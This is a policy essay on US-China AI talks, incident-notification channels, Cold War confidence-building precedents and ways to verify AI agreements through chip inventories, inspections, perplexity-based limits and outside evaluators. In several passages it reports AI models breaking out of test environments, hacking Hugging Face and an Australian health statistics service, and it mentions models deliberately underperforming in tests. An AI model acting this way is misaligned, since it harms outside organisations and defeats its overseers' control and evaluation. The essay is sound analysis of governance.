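The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them at a summit in California the previous November. American national security officials met a delegation from the Chinese foreign ministry and other agencies for a day, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. No second round followed before Biden left office.

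Biden and Xi did agree on something narrower six months later, when they met in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts in nearly the same words, so neither can easily deny it. The United States, Britain and France had already made the commitment, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. The statement doesn't define "control", and it leaves open whether AI may analyse warnings of an incoming attack. If it may, a president could decide to use nuclear weapons because of an AI's mistake.

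### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Donald Trump discussed AI with Xi during a state visit to Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that Chinese officials also use. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, a report for Singapore's Straits Times, wrote that the two leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the visit with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue, but the introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists at Stanford, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

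Relations over AI then got worse. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. China called the accusation groundless. The AI talks still went ahead twelve days later, which suggests that the two governments can discuss the dangers of AI during a dispute over alleged theft.

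Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for the economy, met in New York on September 20. Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Chinese commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under" the mechanism for trade consultations, then in its eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry's spokesman spoke at more length about tariffs and did not mention a notification system.

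Placing AI inside the trade talks has an advantage over the Geneva arrangement, because trade negotiators meet often and can keep returning to the subject. But they don't command armed forces or supervise laboratories. A tariff dispute could also interrupt the AI dialogue, or lead one side to offer cooperation on AI in exchange for a trade concession.

Xi's state visit to Washington, from September 23 to 25, produced the agreement on an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. Each announces a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text, a difference that is probably insignificant.

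The names differ too. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", where the Chinese text uses "AI" in both places. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government still uses the old one. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. A government that did not want to report an embarrassing fault in an ordinary model could therefore argue that a channel for "SI incidents" did not cover it.

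The Chinese foreign ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wu notes that the Chinese statement gave few details. The announcements do not specify whether the two countries would use the military line or the AI channel if an AI weapon malfunctioned.

### Shenzhen and the promised November round

Bessent described the American aims for the dialogue in a speech on November 10, ahead of the leaders' next meeting in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them (Reuters, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Chinese government's public summary of the dialogue had listed neither topic.

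Trump and Xi met on November 19. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to address the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews's *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts Xi's position with Trump's warning during the same visit that regulation could hamper innovation.

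Bessent made the most specific claim the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes. Xinhua's account does not include this agreement. Xi's call for human control is compatible with it, but is a general principle that covers civilian as well as military AI. Bessent's version is weaker evidence of a commitment than the Lima statement until the Chinese government confirms it.

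Bessent also described the agreement in both broad and narrow terms. He spoke of "any military decisions", but also of "major military actions" and of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. Some air defence systems already fire automatically, because a human would be too slow to stop an incoming missile. The broad version would seem to forbid this. The narrow version would permit it, and would also let a drone choose its own targets once a commander had launched the operation. The word "involved" is also less strict than "control", the word used in the Lima statement. An officer who had ten seconds to approve a machine's plan would be involved in the decision but would have no useful control over it.

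It is unclear whether the round of talks promised for November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and Xinhua's account of Shenzhen does not mention one. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, in which case the specialists have not yet met.

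Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects them to address tariff cuts and the trade truce there. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for their "strategic stability". The plan could include AI, though the Chinese announcement doesn't say so.

### How an incident channel would work

A channel of this kind needs agreed rules for its use as well as a telephone line. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told Lim and Kok that designated contact points, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures would help the two sides clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. The procedures would have to include a threshold for sending an alert and some duty to answer one.

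Contact points are the offices that send and receive warnings. They need staff at all hours, interpreters, people who understand how models fail, and quick access to someone with the authority to act. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up such offices, called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchanged notices in standard formats so that less depended on how each notice was worded. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has said who would staff the AI channel. Economic officials negotiated it, but a finance ministry would be an unusual choice to receive an urgent warning about a model attacking a power grid.

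The receiving office uses incident classes to identify the kind of event, such as a model that attacks networks without orders, a stolen model, or a weapon that malfunctions. Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. Chinese companies publish many models that anyone can download, and his description leaves unclear whether China would have to send a warning if criminals in a third country used one in an attack.

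The threshold determines how serious an incident must be before a government has to report it. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could threaten national security and in November of "serious" ones, but both descriptions are too vague to help a duty officer decide whether to call.

An incident from June 2026 shows how hard it is to decide which AI incidents governments should report to each other. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, a model belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's individual records had been exposed, so judged by harm alone, the incident might not need reporting. But if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, investigators there would have found an American system inside a government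 network and had no way to tell an accident from espionage. Christopher LaRoche, in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that EconoTimes summarises, warns that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. A sensible reporting threshold would therefore consider how an incident looks to the other government as well as how much harm it does. The threshold could not be very low, though, or the staff receiving the reports would get so many trivial ones that they stopped reading them.

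A duty to answer would require the receiving office to acknowledge a message within a fixed time and to reply once it knew more. The office would not have to believe the message. The two governments have not announced such a duty, and their public statements don't set out what either side should do after an alert.

Sending an alert is also risky, because a rival learns that a model has escaped control and perhaps which defences failed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could slow progress.

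A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a model for writing down such duties, because it specified the type of incident, the threshold and the first thing to do. The two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try at once to make it harmless. An AI version would be harder to draft, because a company may take weeks to notice what its model has done, whereas officials generally know when a warhead is missing.

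### Does the channel need trust first?

Sun thinks the two sides only need to acknowledge that they are vulnerable to the same dangers, and that the channel "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust". George Chen, a partner at The Asia Group, an American consultancy, considered the September talks a success because both sides had promised to continue, but added that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". He thought later meetings could take up more sensitive subjects, such as distillation and the use of AI in weapons.

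The history of the Washington-Moscow hotline supports Sun. The two governments set it up in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. They did not trust each other, but the crisis had frightened both. The line, which carried text rather than speech, proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the American planes heading towards the area were only going to investigate. Kosygin replied and passed the message to Egypt's president. An AI channel would similarly be meant to let one side explain an alarming event before the other draws its own conclusion.

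The record of American calls to China is much worse. In 1998 the two countries agreed to set up a hotline between their presidents. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military agency. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, and President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call until a week after the attack. In 2001, when an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, Chinese officials did not answer the American ambassador's calls for hours. In 2022 China cancelled several military channels in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the House of Representatives. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined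 to speak to his American counterpart.

In most of these cases the equipment worked and the Chinese side chose not to talk. One common explanation is that Chinese officials will not speak in a crisis until the leadership has agreed on a position, which can take days. Another is that the Chinese government withdraws contact when it thinks the United States has misbehaved, and worries that a reliable hotline would make American forces bolder near its coast. A lack of trust contributes to both, but a more trusting Chinese government might still have been slow to answer in 1999.

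So Sun is right that two governments can open a channel without trusting each other, but the Chinese cases suggest that using it is harder. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, considers the alert system an easily achievable confidence-building measure, which is a limited step, such as a hotline or advance notice, that reduces the risk of misreading the other side. But he also doubts whether the two sides will use it effectively. The practical remedy is to agree in advance that junior staff may acknowledge a message without waiting for their leaders. A reply of only "received, we are checking" commits neither side to anything, and it might have been possible even in 1999.

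Cold War confidence-building measures also count against the strong form of Chen's claim. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships and to meet every year to review complaints. The agreement was substantive because it changed how captains behaved, and the two sides made it while each still had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. The yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when relations were very bad. It helped that naval officers ran them and could discuss a particular collision without reopening every other dispute. This supports moving the AI channel out of the trade talks and giving it to specialists.

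Other measures began modestly and grew stricter. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European states, the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union agreed to give 21 days' notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice period to 42 days and added inspections. Eleven years of practice may have made governments more willing to accept the stricter terms, although much of the change was due to Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985. Chen's view fits this case better, because the most intrusive terms came last.

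### What each agreement puts at risk

How much trust each agreement needs depends largely on how much a state loses if the other exploits its cooperation, which is *P* − *S* in the threshold formula. The entries below are inferences.

| Agreement | What a government could lose if the other side broke it |
|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Officials' time, and any technical information they gave away |
| Incident channel | Time wasted on a false alert, or damage from an attack that it took for an accident |
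| Human control of nuclear weapons | Very little, since automating its own launches would have been dangerous anyway |
| Humans in major military operations | Battles, if machines let the rival's forces act faster |

The military agreement Bessent described would require much more trust than the others. In a conventional war, speed can decide who wins, and a force that waits for human approval could lose to one that does not. Each government would therefore need to be confident that its rival was complying, but this would be hard to check because a commander's decision leaves few traces that a foreign observer could inspect. Competition between the two armed forces is the main reason either country might break the agreement, although Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition".

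### The companies that run the models

Neither government has announced a role for AI companies in the channel, and Lim and Kok describe private-sector involvement as a key missing element. The Cold War comparison is misleading here because the governments connected by the Moscow hotline owned the weapons, whereas private companies run most frontier models. The companies' engineers are usually the first to see that something has gone wrong, have the records needed to explain it, and may be the only people who can shut the model down.

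Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about failures. An American company might worry about its share price and customers, and a Chinese one about punishment by the authorities. Both have foreign rivals that could benefit from news of a failure. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers around the world share models. If they had hacked a Chinese bank, the American government could have warned Beijing only after OpenAI noticed the attack and reported it. A promise to alert the other government within an hour would achieve little if a company could wait several days before telling its own government.

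## How far can verification take the place of trust?

Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or intelligence, that a state is keeping a commitment. If it worked well enough, a government could make a deal even with a rival it expected to cheat. Han's proposal doesn't include verification, and neither the United States nor China has announced any for the promises they have made to each other on AI.

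### "Trust, but verify"

When Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with the Soviet Union in December 1987, he repeated a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". Under the treaty, American inspectors lived for years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah.

The proverb is slightly contradictory, since a government that fully trusted its partner would see no reason to check. By Keating and Ruzicka's test, inspection is a hedge, so a state that insists on it is acting without trust. Amodo's essay *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says that the two countries could slow AI development without "having to naively trust one another", but it also credits nuclear verification with building trust. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, which summarises a brief from the UN's Scientific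 Advisory Board, also lists international trust among the benefits of verification. Verification can both stand in for trust and build it if checking comes first. A government relies on its inspectors at the start, and after years of clean reports it may begin to expect compliance even without inspections. Admitting inspectors can also be an act of trust, because a state risks having what they learn used against it.

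Reagan used the word "trust" for political purposes. In *'Back to the rough ground!'*, Considine (2015) found from Reagan's speeches and his administration's papers that Reagan regularly tied arms control to human rights, arguing that a government that broke faith with its own people could not be trusted to keep faith with foreigners. This put the burden of proof on Moscow whatever it offered on missiles, because it could always be asked to release another prisoner or repeal another law. In January 1988 George Shultz told colleagues that they could "hold them hostage on human rights". Gorbachev's reforms may still have reassured Western leaders, but those leaders also had their own reasons for making reform the test.

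Considine's evidence suggests that verification has a practical advantage. A government that demands trust can keep asking for more, whereas an inspection clause defines what the other side has to do, and both sides can tell whether it has done it.

### What inspection does to the threshold

In the earlier example, a trustworthy state halts a dangerous line of research if it thinks the chance that its rival will halt too is at least one half. Suppose that inspectors have four chances in five of discovering secret research early enough for the victim to restart its own. A victim that finds out in time ends up with the payoff for mutual defection, 1, and one that does not gets 0. On average it can expect 0.8 instead of 0, and the threshold becomes

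(1 − 0.8) / [(1 − 0.8) + (4 − 3)] = 0.2 / 1.2 = 1/6.

Although the state has learned nothing about its rival's motives, it can cooperate with a rival that will probably cheat, because being cheated would now do it little harm.

Inspection also makes cheating less attractive. An untrustworthy state gets 5 if it exploits a partner without being caught, and 1 if it is caught early. If the chance of being caught early is 80%, it can expect 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 from cheating. Cooperation is worth 4, so even an untrustworthy state would rather comply, provided it expects its partner to do the same.

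But inspectors see things that have nothing to do with the agreement. Suppose that cooperating means admitting them, and that the secrets they pick up cost a state 0.9 whatever its rival does. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3.1 and being exploited −0.1, so the threshold is

(1 + 0.1) / [(1 + 0.1) + (3.1 − 3)] = 1.1 / 1.2 = 11/12.

The state now has to be about 92 per cent sure of its rival, which is far more than it needed with no inspectors at all. In this example inspection helps only if the lost secrets cost less than 0.4. If they cost more than 1, the state would refuse to cooperate even with a partner it trusted completely. (These figures keep the state's own payoff for exploiting a partner at 3. If it expected inspectors to catch it too, that payoff would fall and it would need less confidence.)

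### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) base their theory of arms control on this conflict between transparency and security. In their model, one state may arm in secret, while the other watches and can respond by arming itself or going to war. A deal requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would do better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned.

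If monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Cheating would bring an immediate response, so there would be "no need for trust". Deals fail because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn where the permitted ones are and how well the army works. Losing these secrets is more dangerous here than in the numerical example, where the loss was fixed, because it can lead the inspecting state to attack.

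Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three sets of cases that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to its belief that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Saddam also wanted Iran to think that he might still have such weapons. The obstruction convinced other governments that Iraq was hiding something, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to keep Germany weaker, and Britain resisted them because they would expose its own weaknesses. Their most successful agreement limited only the building of large warships, which spies could monitor without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each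 side could monitor by itself. The missile treaty of 1987 was an exception, because both governments had come to think that inspections would reveal less than they had feared.

The conflict is worst where a banned activity is easy to hide or happens near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Production requires a few large plants, but a state could make the bombs in a small workshop on any military base. Frontier AI has features of both. Data centres are large and hard to hide, but one building may hold a company's most valuable model, its customers' data and work for an intelligence agency. The political system also matters, because inspectors learn fewer government secrets in a country with a free press and privately owned sites. The Chinese government therefore probably has more to fear from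 general exposure, while American companies have more technical secrets to lose.

Verification still requires some trust. A state that admits inspectors no longer has to trust its rival to keep the agreement, but it does have to trust that the rival won't misuse what the inspectors see.

### What inspectors could check

Most schemes for verifying AI agreements start with chips because chips, unlike ideas, can be counted. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and few factories can make them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state used its declared computers as it says, and that it has no large undeclared ones.

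A chip inventory would help inspectors find undeclared computers. Manufacturers would number every advanced chip, states would declare where each one was, and inspectors would compare the lists with what they found. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that customs records and visits to chip factories could back this up. The number of lithography machines at a factory, which print circuits onto silicon, limits how many chips it can make. The inventory would be weakest for the many chips already in circulation, which nobody numbered for this purpose.

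Inspectors in a data centre could read the chips' serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and examine activity logs. They could come on fixed dates, live on site as inspectors did at Votkinsk, or arrive at short notice after an accusation, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Counting chips shows what a site could do, but inspectors would depend on logs that the operator may have altered to learn what it actually did.

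Inspectors can test those logs against records of training runs. While training a model, a developer saves snapshots of it, along with the data and code that led from each one to the next. Inspectors choose a few stretches at random, run them again on computers that both sides trust, and check whether they get the same snapshot. Power meters show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity the site used, since a secret run would leave some unexplained. Devices on the cables between chips could copy part of the traffic so that inspectors can compare it with the declared program. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems, such as data and code written to escape detection in a partial re-run, and small differences that arise when computers repeat the same calculation.

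The chips could also do some of the checking by keeping a protected log, reporting their location or signalling that someone was using them for a banned purpose. This would reveal more than any other method, but each government would have to rely on chips that its rival might have designed or altered. Wasil and colleagues cite a commercial precedent from 2021, when the American chip company Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which Nvidia wanted to discourage. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because Nvidia soon mistakenly released software that removed the restriction from one of the cards.

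Interviews and whistleblowers require no new technology. A secret training run takes many skilled people, and any of them might report it or contradict the others in an interview. The American securities regulator pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their reports. International rewards would be harder to arrange, because a Chinese engineer who took money for telling foreigners about a laboratory would risk prosecution as a spy unless a treaty protected such reports.

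Finally, each state can use its own intelligence services without anyone's permission. Satellites can detect construction work, cooling equipment and heat, and spies may learn what a building is for. But a determined government could put a data centre underground, hide its electricity use inside a power station or release its heat into a large body of water. Intelligence is also awkward to use as evidence, because a government that shows how it knows about a violation may lose the source.

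### What is ready and what is out of reach

These studies broadly agree on which methods could start soon. Wasil and colleagues note that governments already use satellites, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers for similar purposes. The expertise for inspections also exists, but somebody has to decide what standards the inspectors would apply. Reporting by chips needs hardware and software that engineers have yet to develop. Baker and colleagues likewise think that staff-based methods could be used with little preparation, but that a cheat could probably get round chip-based devices until much more research is done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) finds that physical inspection can often stand in for immature technology, though this means accepting more of the intrusion that Coe and Vaynman consider the main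 obstacle.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which agreements states could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. It makes pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread training across many small sites and that armed forces would use AI for secret work.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years' effort? |
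|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The most important change is in the rules for data centres, since these would include any limit on training. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme that would require simple monitoring devices in data centres and a separate facility that both sides had inspected and could trust. The facility would analyse evidence from the monitored sites and release only the result, so a government would learn whether its rival had kept to the rules without learning anything about the model. The five-year estimate is a judgement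 about what engineers could achieve if governments paid for the work, counted from when the work starts.

Weapons remain hard to verify even after that effort. A drone is small and mobile, its operator has good reason to hide how it works, and a software update can change its behaviour after an inspector has left. The agreement Bessent described, to keep humans involved in military decisions, is hard to verify for these reasons.

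Verification also can't reach some civilian activity. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave small-scale computing unmonitored, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary users. But a researcher can discover a better training method with few chips, and a company can use distillation to reproduce some of a stronger model's abilities without repeating all the work that went into it. A model may also deliberately perform badly in a test, which Harack and colleagues discuss as "sandbagging". Finally, verifying compliance with a rule doesn't show that the rule is good enough, since a model could stay within a computing limit and still be dangerous.

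### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Much of this work borrows from nuclear inspection. States declare how much uranium and plutonium they have to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors weigh samples, attach numbered seals that show tampering, and investigate any shortfall. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines what each of the agency's tools could offer for AI. The resemblance is closest for hardware. Few plants can enrich uranium and few can make advanced chips, so in both cases inspectors can concentrate on a small number of places. Inspections with limited access have also worked between rivals. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to carry out 18 inspections each a year, mainly to count missiles and warheads.

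The comparison with nuclear material no longer holds once a model has been trained, because anyone with access to the model's weights can copy them onto a few disks, while a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place. An inspector who had accounted for every chip in a country still wouldn't know how many copies of its best model existed or who had them.

Ordinary commercial use also makes AI hard to verify. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses are hardest to reach when outsiders can't tell the two uses apart and the technology is widespread in both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to see a great deal, and every visit exposes something valuable. Both conditions apply to AI. The same chips can train a medical assistant and, hours later, a program for finding flaws in foreign networks.

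Inspectors would also have to work faster. Leading AI companies are often only months apart, so a secret three-month training run could give a cheating state the advantage it wanted before an annual inspection. In the numerical example, if inspectors discovered the run only after the rival had finished it, the exploited state's payoff would still be 0 and the threshold would return to one half.

Nuclear history also shows that verification can fail even when the technology works. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency arrangements in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, as *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. Inspections can continue only while the host government allows them. A government may also ignore another state's violation to save the treaty, and critics of arms control have long accused American administrations of doing so. A state that expects no response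 to its violations has little reason to stop.

Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage of a threshold for how much missing material is too much, and nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb, and it designs its checks to detect the loss of that much.

### Choosing a limit that someone can measure

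For years the usual proposal was to limit the amount of computing used in training. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this is a stand-in. They would prefer to restrict models by how safe they are, but think researchers understand AI safety too poorly to write such a rule. Inspectors can estimate computing from chips and electricity, which makes it convenient to limit. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount.

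OpenAI proposed a different measure in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that companies should track how well their models predict text (Pachocki, 2026). At each step in a text, a model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next, so a lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69, and one that always gave it nine tenths would score about 0.11.

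On OpenAI's test texts, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further large changes in ability between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a stated milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example is a successor to monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

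Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea eight days later. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. An arms control negotiator would want to settle the checks and penalties before discussing where to set the limit.

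Scores are already hard to compare between companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, noted that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2. A company whose software splits the word into two tokens would report an average loss of 0.6 per token, while one whose software splits it into three would report 0.4, making its model look much more advanced. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but companies would also have to agree on the test texts and on how to run the test.

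Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The company published its own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and improves from feedback. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, about 0.876 against 0.902, so a regulator using loss alone would have restricted GPT-4.5 first, although it scored 137 on the index and o3 scored 149.

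Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that developers can shift the score by changing how they train a model or how they format the test. Under a limit, they would want the score to understate the model's ability, which is easier to arrange than overstating it. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

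Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using loss as the only limit. They count less against what Pachocki wrote, since he also asked for "other measurements", and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a widely read blog post, likewise welcomed the score as one measure among several. But negotiators would have to define each added measure, and inspectors would have to check it. Inspectors could estimate computing from outside a building, but they would need access to the model to measure its loss or its ability to evade monitoring. The measures that track danger most closely therefore expose the most secrets. Pachocki acknowledged that even publishing OpenAI's scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", and those competitors are companies in the same country that say they want the same thing.

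### Evaluators inside the laboratory

A small working model of such access already exists. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said that it would let outside evaluators from several organisations see about as much as its own risk teams do. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as the share of AI research that AI itself carries out.

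METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the results of one such visit in November 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the findings depended heavily on the missing information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

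The arrangement gives outsiders more than the company's word, and the right to disclose redactions matters because it at least lets readers know how much is missing. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement about the redacted evidence. That requires a lot of trust in this case, because METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that, even with full access, both it and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together.

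Rival governments could not simply copy this. A Chinese official would be reading the conclusions of an American organisation invited in by an American company. Anthropic can show METR its secrets because METR doesn't build competing models, and the redactions keep those secrets from everyone else. If China sent its own inspectors instead, the secrets would be lost as soon as the inspectors saw them. The two states would need inspectors from a country they both trusted, or a facility like the one Harack and colleagues describe, which would examine the evidence and release only the result.

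## What are the strongest arguments for and against making trust the basis?

Inspection reduces the trust that a government needs, but it exposes secrets and can't reach everything that matters. Han's answer is more trust between states, which Han calls "the cornerstone of international cooperation". Defending so strong a claim requires showing that governments cannot keep AI secure without trust, not only that trust would be useful. To rebut it, an opponent only has to show that some other means would work as well.

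### Exposure to other countries' accidents

In the summer of 2026, AI models at several laboratories went beyond the tests their developers had set. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, an analysis by Dylan Welch, lists cases involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Moonshot in China. Some of the American models broke into the computers of organisations unconnected with the tests.

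These cases support the argument that each state's security depends partly on safeguards that foreigners run. Any laboratory with a capable model may lose control of it, and the damage may occur abroad, as when an OpenAI model got into an Australian health statistics service. The government of the affected country has no authority over the laboratory.

The first two premises are better established for American laboratories than for Chinese ones. Moonshot's model, Kimi K3, reached the internet from a test environment run by Frontier Security, an American company. *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026) reports that it only looked up answers on public websites and attacked nothing. Frontier Security blamed a lack of safeguards in the model. The British government's AI Security Institute, which makes the testing software, rejected the company's account and said the testers had configured the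 software themselves. So China has clearer evidence that it is exposed to American mistakes than the United States has that it is exposed to Chinese ones. However, Kimi K3 is openly available to developers (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026), so any fault in it could cause trouble far from China, and neither government could recall every copy.

The stakes may also be rising. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents that behave as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face, but are more capable, could take over much of the internet. This is a forecast, and his company builds such systems, but he bases it partly on similar, milder incidents at Anthropic.

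Still, one government can depend on another without trusting it, just as a town below a dam depends on the dam's owner whether or not it trusts him. The incidents give each government a reason to want the other's safeguards to work, and rational trust is based on shared interests of this kind. But each government needs information about the other's safeguards before it has reason to believe they work, so the argument supports warnings and shared testing methods more directly than it supports trust.

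### Fear and haste

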